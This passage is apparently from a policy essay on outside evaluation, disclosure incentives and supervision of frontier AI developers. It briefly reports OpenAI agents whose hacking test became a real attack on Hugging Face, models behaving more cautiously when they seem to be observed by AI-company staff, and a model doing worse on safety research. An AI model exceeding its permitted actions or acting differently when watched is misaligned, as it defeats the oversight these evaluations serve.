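OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except the broad scope and terms of the work. METR states that, except where noted in the report, no redaction was important to its conclusions. It also admits that the investigators knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. METR still stands by its conclusions.

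A commenter on the forum LessWrong argued that no other industry would call a report like *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* independent, because OpenAI could edit it and could refuse to let the same people investigate the next incident. Another replied that the report was limited but much better than having only the company's version. Both are right, because the investigators produced detailed evidence that no outsider could have gathered from published sources, but they did so on questions that OpenAI had approved. METR wants companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate or review the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

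### Evaluators with an employee's access

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes an embedded assessment as one in which independent evaluators, usually working in a developer's offices, get roughly the same access to its systems, staff and documents as an employee doing similar work. Evaluators placed inside developers have found weaknesses the developers had not known about.

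In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to a permanent arrangement of this sort. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that embedded evaluators would verify that a company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help to assess both its finished models and how it trains them. By November, Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators, and he wanted the law to require companies to have them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise in September, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

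A promise of embedded evaluators can mean many things. Charnock and colleagues identify seven choices that a developer and its evaluators have to make. The table compares the investigation at OpenAI with what Charnock and colleagues recommend for six of these choices.

| Choice | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What to examine | Seven agreed questions about one incident | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what agents can do, and whether models share their developer's aims |
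| Sources of information | Data that OpenAI supplied, and interviews | Systems, staff and documents |
| Length | Six days | Continuous |
| Timing | After the incident | Before incidents, with extra investigations after serious ones |
| Terms | Negotiated for this case | Agreed in advance |
| Publication | One detailed report, with redactions | A detailed report at least every three months, with narrow limits on redaction |

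The seventh choice is whom evaluators can tell if the developer ignores a serious problem. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators go first to a named senior employee, then to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government agency.

Even under the recommended terms, developers could refuse a request for information if they gave the evaluator a specific reason, and they could redact sensitive details. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Anthropic reserves the right to remove information that is proprietary, legally privileged or sensitive for security, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The two kinds of information may be hard to separate. If an evaluator finds that a monitoring system misses a third of dangerous actions, a precise description of the gap would both embarrass the company and help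 an attacker. Charnock and colleagues therefore want the evaluator to keep editorial control and to state whether the redactions affect its conclusions.

Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both wanted significant control over publication because they worry about trade secrets. The concern is reasonable, since an evaluator who has seen how one company trains its models could later work for a rival. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking a job at a bank they supervised, and AI evaluators could accept a similar restriction.

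Charnock and colleagues also mention exit clauses, which could let a developer withdraw before the evaluator publishes. These would recreate the problem with the antidepressant trials. If developers hosted ten assessments and withdrew from the three with the worst results, the public would see only seven fairly reassuring reports.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Embedded evaluators are in a weaker position, because bank supervisors work for the government and a bank can't ask them to leave. Krywko quotes two specialists who also worry about evaluators becoming friends with the staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, expects evaluators to find criticism harder if they have a desk at the company and go to staff drinks. Lilian Edwards, a professor of technology law, calls the arrangement a recipe for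 "cultural capture". But Chiodo also thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, and that access is easiest to get from inside. Rotating the evaluators, or having a second organisation review their work from outside, would reduce the danger while keeping that access.

AI models may also respond differently to insiders. Krywko describes an experiment in which the research organisation Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who they appeared to be working for. The models answered somewhat more cautiously when the user seemed to be an employee of an AI company. The average effect was small, but an evaluator with a company account could see slightly better behaviour than a customer would.

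### Do companies change course?

A good evaluation does little for safety if the company ignores it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, looks for public evidence of what happens after an evaluation. It covers 449 reports by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. It identifies 1,120 findings in them, of which 211 described a hazard in an identifiable model or company that was credible by the standards of developers' own frameworks.

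They judged 179 of the 211 findings to concern a significant risk. For 154 of those 179 (86%), they found no documented company response that was specific and proportionate. Governments took up 40 of the 211 in some form, but only one case involved binding action.

These figures cover only public responses. A response counted only if the company described a particular fix, such as a new safeguard, and linked it to the outside finding. A company that quietly repaired a fault would appear to have done nothing, though it may have good reason not to publicize a security fix. But even if companies had secretly dealt with half of the 154 findings, 77 would remain, or 43% of all the significant ones, and a regulator couldn't tell which ones. When the FDA finds a problem in a drug trial, it can refuse approval until the company answers. Few AI evaluators have a comparable power.

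The method also uses developers' frameworks as the standard for what counts as a hazard. That makes the result harder for companies to dismiss, since they chose the standard, but the 86% figure doesn't cover findings on risks those frameworks leave out.

### Levels of assurance

Two outside reviews can deserve very different amounts of trust even if they have the same name. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four *AI Assurance Levels* to distinguish them. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly judge a particular system. An auditor at the higher levels relies less on the company's account and examines the whole organisation.

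| Level | What it offers | Proposed use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of existing practice | Baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of risks across the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Stronger assurance than AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

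Suppose a company reports that it monitors 95% of its AI agents' work. An auditor with limited access might check that the figure matches a summary the company provides. An auditor with deeper access could recalculate it from the logs. To rule out deception, the auditor would also have to show that the company hadn't kept a second set of agents out of the logs, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably.

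A level describes how much confidence an audit deserves, but the auditor could still be checking only the risks the company chose. The proposal separately recommends that auditors set their own measures and criteria instead of confirming the company's, and that they cover four kinds of risk, one of which includes addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm. Developers' frameworks rarely set thresholds for such harms, so an auditor who followed this advice would add risks to the company's list as well as check those already on it.

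Many contributors to the proposal work for organisations that carry out or promote audits, such as METR and Apollo, and would gain from its adoption. But they also ask for restrictions on themselves, including disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people moving between auditors and developers, and a body to supervise auditors.

### A small field with close ties

Few organisations can do this work. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, or nobody can check that role's work. Charnock and colleagues accept that embedded assessments would take staff away from other evaluations, but they expect demand to attract more people. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that small organisations could combine their specialists. Neither remedy will work quickly, so a law that made evaluation compulsory now might mostly produce weak evaluations. Johnson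 (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all* that more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September calling for standards.

Critics also object that the evaluators are too close to one another and to the companies. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports complaints about METR's links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and counts preventing AI catastrophe among its priorities. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee recently moved to METR.

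METR replies that it takes no money from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials add that the field has always been small, and that people who have built frontier models are well placed to test them. These replies answer the suspicion of personal favours fairly well, but they are less convincing about which risks evaluators choose to examine. People who came into AI because they feared a catastrophe will tend to look for catastrophes, which the developers' frameworks already concentrate on. Such evaluators could be fully independent of OpenAI and still overlook job losses or emotional reliance on chatbots. A regulator can correct for this by hiring evaluators with other backgrounds, such as psychologists and labour economists. The European Commission, for example, used psychologists and psychiatrists to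 examine TikTok.

Government institutes don't depend on developers for money, but outsiders may learn less about their work. In July, Whitford (2026) reported in *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* that technology companies and policy groups were worried about how little the US government disclosed as it began to influence the release of frontier models. Civilian and intelligence agencies also seemed to be coordinating poorly. In November, PBS News wrote in *AP sources* (2026) that officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

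Some secrecy is necessary, because a published test of whether a model can help build a weapon might help somebody build one, and developers could game the test. Government testers can also work with classified information about weapons. But a government has its own reasons to play down a risk, for example if it wants its country's companies to stay ahead of China's. An institute could keep its test questions secret and still publish which risks it tested, which models it had access to and whether the developer fixed the problems it found.

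## What the cases share and where they differ

Companies supplied much of the evidence in all nine cases. The sources of the other four parts of the risk model varied, and both companies' and regulators' contributions had gaps.

| Case | List of risks | Scenarios | Evidence | Estimates and thresholds | Check | What went missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank capital rules | Basel Committee | Committee's formulas, banks' price simulations | Banks | Banks' estimates, Committee's thresholds | Supervisors, back-tests | Part of the risk on loans and trades, mainly at banks short of capital |
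| Bank stress tests | Authorities | Authorities | Banks | Fed's models in the US, banks' models in the EU | Supervisors | A steep fall in house prices (OFHEO), contagion between banks (the Fed) |
| Drugs and pesticides | Regulators | Regulators and companies | Companies | Companies first, then regulators | Regulators | Merck's own count of deaths on Vioxx, nine brain studies |
| Boeing 737 MAX | FAA standards, Boeing's analysis | Boeing | Boeing | Boeing's ratings, FAA's limits | Mostly Boeing staff acting for the FAA | Slow reactions by pilots, the full effects of one faulty sensor |
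| Online platforms | EU law, in broad areas | Platforms | Platforms | Platforms | Auditors the platforms pay, then the Commission | Harm from designs that hold attention |
| Safety frameworks | Developers | Developers | Mostly developers | Developers | Mostly developers | Emotional reliance, job loss |
| EU code of practice | Four fixed risks, plus any the developer finds | Developers, with others on order from contractors | Developers and outside evaluators | Developers | AI Office | Discrimination, which is no longer mandatory |
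| US state laws | Legislatures | Developers | Developers | Developers | State officials, and an auditor in Illinois | Manipulation, large harms made up of many small incidents |
| Evaluators and institutes | Evaluators, developers or both | Evaluators, developers or both | Evaluators, using access and data from developers | Mostly developers | Evaluators | A hacking test that became a real attack |

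In most of these cases, a legislature or regulator wrote at least some of the list of risks, but a complete list did not guarantee a complete risk model. Banks reported on the risks the Basel Committee named but understated some of them. TikTok added rabbit holes to its assessment but gave little support for its rating of that risk. A regulator that takes over only the list should expect gaps in developers' scenarios, evidence and estimates rather than in the list.

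The regulators' own work tended to go out of date, including OFHEO's mortgage model and the FAA's assumption about how pilots would react. The companies best placed to notice these errors benefited from them.

### When silence gives a company away

In theory, companies would disclose their risks even if no law required it. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published this argument, known as the *unravelling* result, in 1981. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews the later research on it.

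Five hypothetical AI companies sell products that cause expected harm of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per customer, in some common unit. If none of them publishes its test results, customers assume the average, 30, so the companies at 10 and 20 gain by publishing. The average among the other three is 40, so the company at 30 publishes too, and then the company at 40. Only the company at 50 stays silent, and customers can infer that it is the most dangerous.

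If markets worked like this, only the worst companies would object to disclosure laws. Yet in 1998 the US National Restaurant Association strongly opposed a rule requiring every restaurant in Los Angeles County to display its hygiene grade. Dranove and Jin list many assumptions that can fail. For instance, customers may not notice or understand the results, and publishing them may be expensive.

Bad news about one product can also hurt a whole industry. Dranove and Jin use this to explain why all cigarette makers were reluctant to disclose the long-term harm of smoking, even if some cigarettes were less harmful than others. AI developers could have a similar reason to avoid the subject of emotional reliance, because even the company with the least addictive chatbot would be telling its customers that chatbots can be addictive.

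For a regulator, the most important failure is that outsiders may not know whether a company has anything to disclose, a problem Dye (1985) identified in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*. Suppose the example had ten companies, two at each level of harm, and only one of each pair tested its product. The five untested companies have nothing to publish, and their average harm is 30. If the tested companies at 40 and 50 also stay silent, the average for all seven silent companies is about 34. Customers then assume that each of the seven has a harm level of about 34, which benefits the two that know theirs is higher.

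Syngenta's brain study on abamectin stayed hidden from European regulators for years because they could not tell whether a company had left out a study or had never done it.

### A study that doesn't pay

Lawmakers can make disclosure compulsory, but a company can't disclose what it hasn't found out. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, show with a mathematical model that a duty to disclose makes companies investigate less, because they can no longer keep a bad result to themselves. Shavell had made the basic point in 1994. The public may be better or worse off, because it learns of bad results that companies already have but misses good results that they would otherwise have discovered and advertised.

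A developer might be deciding whether to study if its chatbot makes lonely users dependent on it. The study costs $3 million. There is a 20% chance that the hazard is real, and disclosing it would then cost $100 million in lost sales and redesign. There is an 80% chance of a clean result, which would earn the developer $5 million in extra sales. In millions of dollars, the expected value of doing the study is:

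0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 100 − 3 = 4 − 20 − 3 = −19

Under a duty to disclose, the developer is better off not running the study. Without the duty, it could hide a bad result, and the study would be worth 4 − 3, or $1 million. The regulator would not learn of a bad result under either rule, but without the duty someone at the company would know about the hazard and might reduce it.

The threat of lawsuits can change the decision. If the developer doesn't look and the hazard is real, injured users may sue. The developer's expected cost from not looking is 20% of the damages multiplied by the chance that a court holds it liable. If looking would avert all of that liability, the developer looks only when this cost exceeds $19 million, so the damages multiplied by the chance of liability must exceed $95 million. Damages of $500 million would be enough if that chance were 20%, but not if it were 15%.

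But no company can pay more than it is worth. If this developer is worth $400 million, it won't investigate unless its chance of being held liable is almost 24%, no matter how much harm the chatbot could do. Larger developers face the same limit when a catastrophe would cost more than the company is worth.

A regulator could require the study instead and make the expected penalty for skipping it more than $19 million. Polinsky and Shavell agree that compulsory disclosure would be desirable if the government could perfectly control what companies investigate, but they point out that regulators don't know enough to do so. US rules, for instance, require manufacturers to test bicycle brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test how well mattresses resist fire, but not whether the smoke is toxic.

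The regulator could also make it cheaper to admit the hazard, but the cost would have to fall from $100 million to less than $5 million before the study paid for itself. That is unrealistic if the hazard is serious, because much of the cost comes from fixing the product.

Polinsky and Shavell's model gives a more hopeful result under *strict liability*, where a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it was careful. Customers can then count on compensation, so a duty to disclose makes no difference, and the company still has a reason to investigate. But this result depends on the company being able to pay and the victims being its customers. An epidemic started with an AI model's help would probably meet neither condition.

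### Testing the theory on the cases

Dye's account fits the clearest cases of withholding. Merck kept its most alarming analysis of deaths among Vioxx patients from the FDA, and Boeing's staff didn't tell the FAA about the simulator test in which a pilot reacted too slowly. Both regulators knew about the product but not about that result, so the companies' silence didn't make them suspicious. The German banks probably withheld something too, judging by the interest rates they charged.

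The theory is less convincing for risks that companies had not studied. Boeing never properly analysed the stronger version of MCAS, and OpenAI never properly studied how its hacking tests might turn into an attack. In the worked example, a company considers a study and decides against it, but OpenAI's account contains no sign of such a decision, and Boeing had a strong commercial reason to fix a fault that could destroy its aircraft. A failure to think of the danger explains both cases at least as well.

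The best evidence that disclosure duties discourage companies from looking for information they would have to disclose comes from the chemical companies that blamed the EPA's fines for their reluctance to search their archives. This is weaker evidence than a count of cancelled studies would be, because the companies had an interest in blaming the fines.

Some omissions had nothing to do with secrecy, because anyone could read the lists of covered risks and object. Developers' frameworks set few or no thresholds for emotional reliance and job loss, California's law leaves out manipulation, and the Fed's stress test leaves out contagion between banks. Public authorities made two of these three choices, so a narrow scope is not always a sign of commercial motives.

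Companies also reported bad news, usually when withholding it would have hurt them or disclosing it did them little harm. The makers of antidepressants, who gave the FDA even their failed trials, and Anthropic, when it wrote its prospectus, had much to lose by withholding bad news. Banks with plenty of capital risked little by being honest, as did OpenAI when it reported that one of its models did worse work on safety research.

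OpenAI's announcement that it couldn't rule out a critical cyber capability is harder to explain this way, because acting on the risk was expensive. The Hugging Face attack may have made it riskier than usual to stay silent, but some people at these companies also seem to want the public to know about the dangers. A regulator can welcome that candour without depending on it, because a company can become less candid at any time.

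### What the scandals can't show

Investigators usually examine a company's files because something has gone wrong, so scandals are a poor guide to how often companies leave out risks. Suppose 1,000 companies submit risk assessments, 50 of them omit something serious, and ten of those 50 have disasters that lead to inquiries. Investigators would find a serious omission in all ten cases, although 95% of the companies left out nothing serious.

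Selection can also make omissions look rarer than they are. In the same example, 40 companies omit a serious risk and nobody finds out, so counting only scandals would miss four-fifths of the omissions. Risks that a company found and fixed before anyone got hurt rarely lead to an inquiry either.

Studies that begin with a whole group avoid most of this problem. For example, Mie and Rudén's comparison of pesticide files measured the rate of omission, but it did not test whether companies favoured omissions that helped their business.

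The comparison of syndicated loans comes closest to such a test. It found that banks short of capital gave lower risk estimates for the same borrowers. This is better evidence of biased reporting than the Vioxx or Boeing scandals, although the banks were estimating the size of a risk that was already on the list. Studies of AI developers have mostly examined what companies promise or publish, which can't show whether a company left something out because of self-interest or for another reason.

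### How frontier AI differs

The banks have records of their losses, but the gravest harms from AI have never happened, so developers have no better basis than a government for estimating them. This counts against using developers' estimates, especially because a company could understate the risk of a rare catastrophe for years without anyone being able to prove it wrong.

AI also lacks agreed endpoints. A drug company and the FDA can agree on a questionnaire score before a trial begins, but no test is similarly accepted as a measure of whether an AI model is safe. Developers have a reasonable claim to help design the tests because they see new abilities first. But a company that can choose among many measures can pick a flattering one, as the makers of antidepressants did in journal articles, which is a reason to fix the measures before the results are in.

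Frontier AI changes so fast that a yearly inspection would mostly cover models that no longer exist, which favours developers as a source of evidence. But this speed also makes developers' written reports less useful, so it is a stronger reason to give regulators continuous access to developers' data than to rely on developers' summaries.

With so few frontier developers, a regulator could afford to oversee each one closely, but it would learn less by comparing them. The ECB could look for outliers among 110 banks' scenarios, while an AI regulator would have only a handful, from companies whose staff read one another's frameworks and sometimes change employers. If every developer overlooks the same danger, comparing their scenarios won't reveal it.

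Some harms from frontier AI may happen only once, and this difference from the other cases counts most against relying on developers. Aviation authorities grounded the 737 MAX after two crashes, and Merck withdrew Vioxx because of better evidence after years of use. Both industries corrected a company's risk model after people had died. A regulator can't plan to learn this way about an AI system that escapes human control or an engineered epidemic.

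### Requiring companies to plan

Most existing AI law requires companies to analyse their own hazards and plan how to control them. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) call this approach management-based in *Management-Based Regulation*. Other kinds of regulation prescribe particular equipment or set a limit on the harm itself.

US meat plants have had to plan this way since the Department of Agriculture issued new rules in 1996. A plant that cooks sausages might identify undercooking as a hazard, set a minimum temperature, record the temperature of each batch, and state what it will do if a batch falls short. Government inspectors can read the plan and the records, and can also take their own samples of the meat.

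Coglianese and Lazer argue that this approach suits an industry whose companies differ from one another or change quickly, if the government also finds the harm hard to measure. Frontier AI meets both conditions. Companies know most about their own operations, and staff may take rules more seriously if their own employer wrote them. Requiring a plan can also make a company study a danger it would not otherwise have paid to investigate, which partly remedies the problem in the worked example.

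A plan does little good if the company has no reason to carry it out. A Massachusetts law requires companies that use toxic chemicals to look for ways to use less, but doesn't require them to act on what they find. This can work because using fewer chemicals often saves money. An AI developer has a similar incentive to carry out a plan to prevent the theft of its models, since theft would hurt the developer. It has less incentive to carry out a plan to make its chatbot less absorbing, because that would reduce revenue.

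Coglianese and Lazer accept that companies will probably not carry out costly plans in ways that serve the public unless the regulator can force them to. Management-based rules are therefore weakest against risks that threaten the business. If the company also chooses which risks to plan for, the regulator may never see the plans it needs to enforce.

### Supervisors with access to the company

Bank-style supervisors could look for what the plan omits. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* recommends using them only when no other form of regulation can do the job, the goal is important enough to justify giving officials wide discretion, and supervision has a realistic chance of success.

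Supervision works well against the problem Dye identified, because officials who can read internal documents and question staff can find out whether a company has a result it isn't reporting. Polinsky and Shavell assume that private auditors can't find this out, but that a state with the power to compel testimony sometimes can. Supervisors can also ask questions the company didn't expect, which makes supervision harder to game than a standard report.

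The cost is manageable, but recruiting enough people with the right skills would be harder. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest US bank holding companies. At 20 people each, supervising five AI developers would take 100 people, more than twice the roughly 40 in the AI safety unit of the EU's AI Office.

A more serious objection is *capture*, in which officials come to serve the industry they oversee. Some may hope to work later for a company they supervise. Others may spend so long with its staff that they start to see its risks as the staff do. Capture is more dangerous under supervision than under fixed rules because supervisors have wide discretion and do much of their work in confidence, which can make it hard for outsiders to tell a lenient decision from a sensible one.

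Regulators can reduce the risk of capture by rotating supervisors every few years, making them wait before joining a company they supervised, and having one team examine the same issue at several companies. But rotation loses knowledge about the company, and a long waiting period would discourage AI researchers from becoming supervisors. Even so, capture is a weaker argument against supervision than it first appears, because a regulator that sees only what the company sends it already depends on the company's view.

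Teams that each follow one company can also miss dangers that spread between companies. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) gives the example of a jailbreak, a technique for getting round an AI system's safeguards, that works on one developer's agents and may work on similar agents elsewhere before any company's own review catches it. Mehta proposes that developers and outside testers report such findings in a standard format to a government clearinghouse, which would look for patterns across companies and pass each report to a group responsible for that kind of threat.

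### A second risk model

The regulator could also build or buy its own risk model and compare it with the developer's. This would be useful even if the regulator's model were worse. If the developer overlooks 30% of the serious scenarios, the regulator overlooks 40%, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 12% (0.3 × 0.4). If the regulator's staff start from the developer's framework, they will tend to overlook the same scenarios as the developer, and the share missed by both could be as high as 30%. The staff should therefore write their own scenarios before they read the developer's.

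The approach becomes dangerous if the official model replaces the companies' models, because a mistake in it then affects the whole industry, as a mistake in OFHEO's model affected both Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Barr warned of the same danger in a "model monoculture" among banks.

A single formula could mislead an AI regulator. *Effective Compute-at-Risk*, one of the measures Mehta proposes, multiplies the computing power used to train a model by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how independently the model can act and the other for how many systems and users it can affect. For example, a hypothetical model was trained with 100 units of computing power and has an independence factor of 0.9. In a closed test environment, its reach factor might be 0.01, so it scores 0.9. If it escapes and its reach factor rises to 0.5, it scores 45, fifty times as much.

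OpenAI's agents were in a test environment before they attacked Hugging Face, so a score calculated a week earlier could have looked reassuring. Mehta anticipates part of this problem by setting a minimum reach for very capable models and having officials recalculate the score when a model's reach changes. But officials can recalculate only after they learn of the change. If all developers used the same formula, it could make every badly secured test look safe.

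This is a strong argument against giving one official model the final word, but a weak one against having a second model. When the regulator's estimate differs from the developer's, officials can ask both sides for their reasons. With only one estimate, they may not notice that there is anything to ask about.

### Licensed private verifiers

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that the government set the outcomes it wants and license several private regulators to develop the methods. These regulators would compete for AI companies' business, and each would write its own technical requirements. To reduce fraud, for example, one might require developers to check customers' identities while another required them to monitor for suspicious use. The government could compare the results, and a mistake by one private regulator would affect only its own clients.

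US states have begun to adopt voluntary forms of the idea. Connecticut has passed a law on independent verification, according to Fathom, a group that campaigns for such laws and sponsored California's SB 813. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, says California's verifiers must be independent of the companies they assess. The bill gives the state until January 2028 to take the steps required to select and regulate them, according to the legislative record in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

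An early version of SB 813 would also have helped certified companies in court by having judges presume that they took reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. Legislators removed this provision. In the worked example, it would have made the developer less likely to be held liable, and so given it less reason to study the hazard. A thorough verifier might have made up for that, but a superficial one would have left the public less protected than before.

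When verifiers compete, a company may choose the most lenient one. Hadfield and Clark answer that the private regulators would not compete on how far they achieve public goals, because the government would hold them all to the outcomes it had set. This answer works well for fraud, which the government can count, but poorly for a catastrophe that has never happened, because a lenient verifier could keep its licence for years without its leniency showing in the results.

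Who pays the verifier also matters. X replaced the only auditor that had given a platform a negative opinion on systemic risks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes a proposal from Anthropic for government or pooled funding, which would keep evaluators from depending financially on any one developer. The government could also assign verifiers to companies instead of letting companies choose. Share ownership is another financial tie. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that many experts own shares in frontier AI companies, and recommends that lead auditors have no direct stake in a company they audit.

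The committee's analysis also quotes business groups that called the supply of AI auditing "virtually non-existent". The groups opposed a bill to regulate auditors, so they had reason to exaggerate, but the shortage is real enough to limit how quickly a licensing system could work.

Licensing independent verifiers doesn't determine which risks they examine. In June 2026 Amodei proposed compulsory third-party testing for cyber risks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. A law with that list would force companies to face one risk that threatens their business, automated research, but would omit persuasion and emotional reliance. Under a federal discussion draft from the same month, licensed verifiers would judge whether a developer's framework was adequate, which goes further than a compliance audit. They would still need a list of risks from another source to judge the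 framework against.
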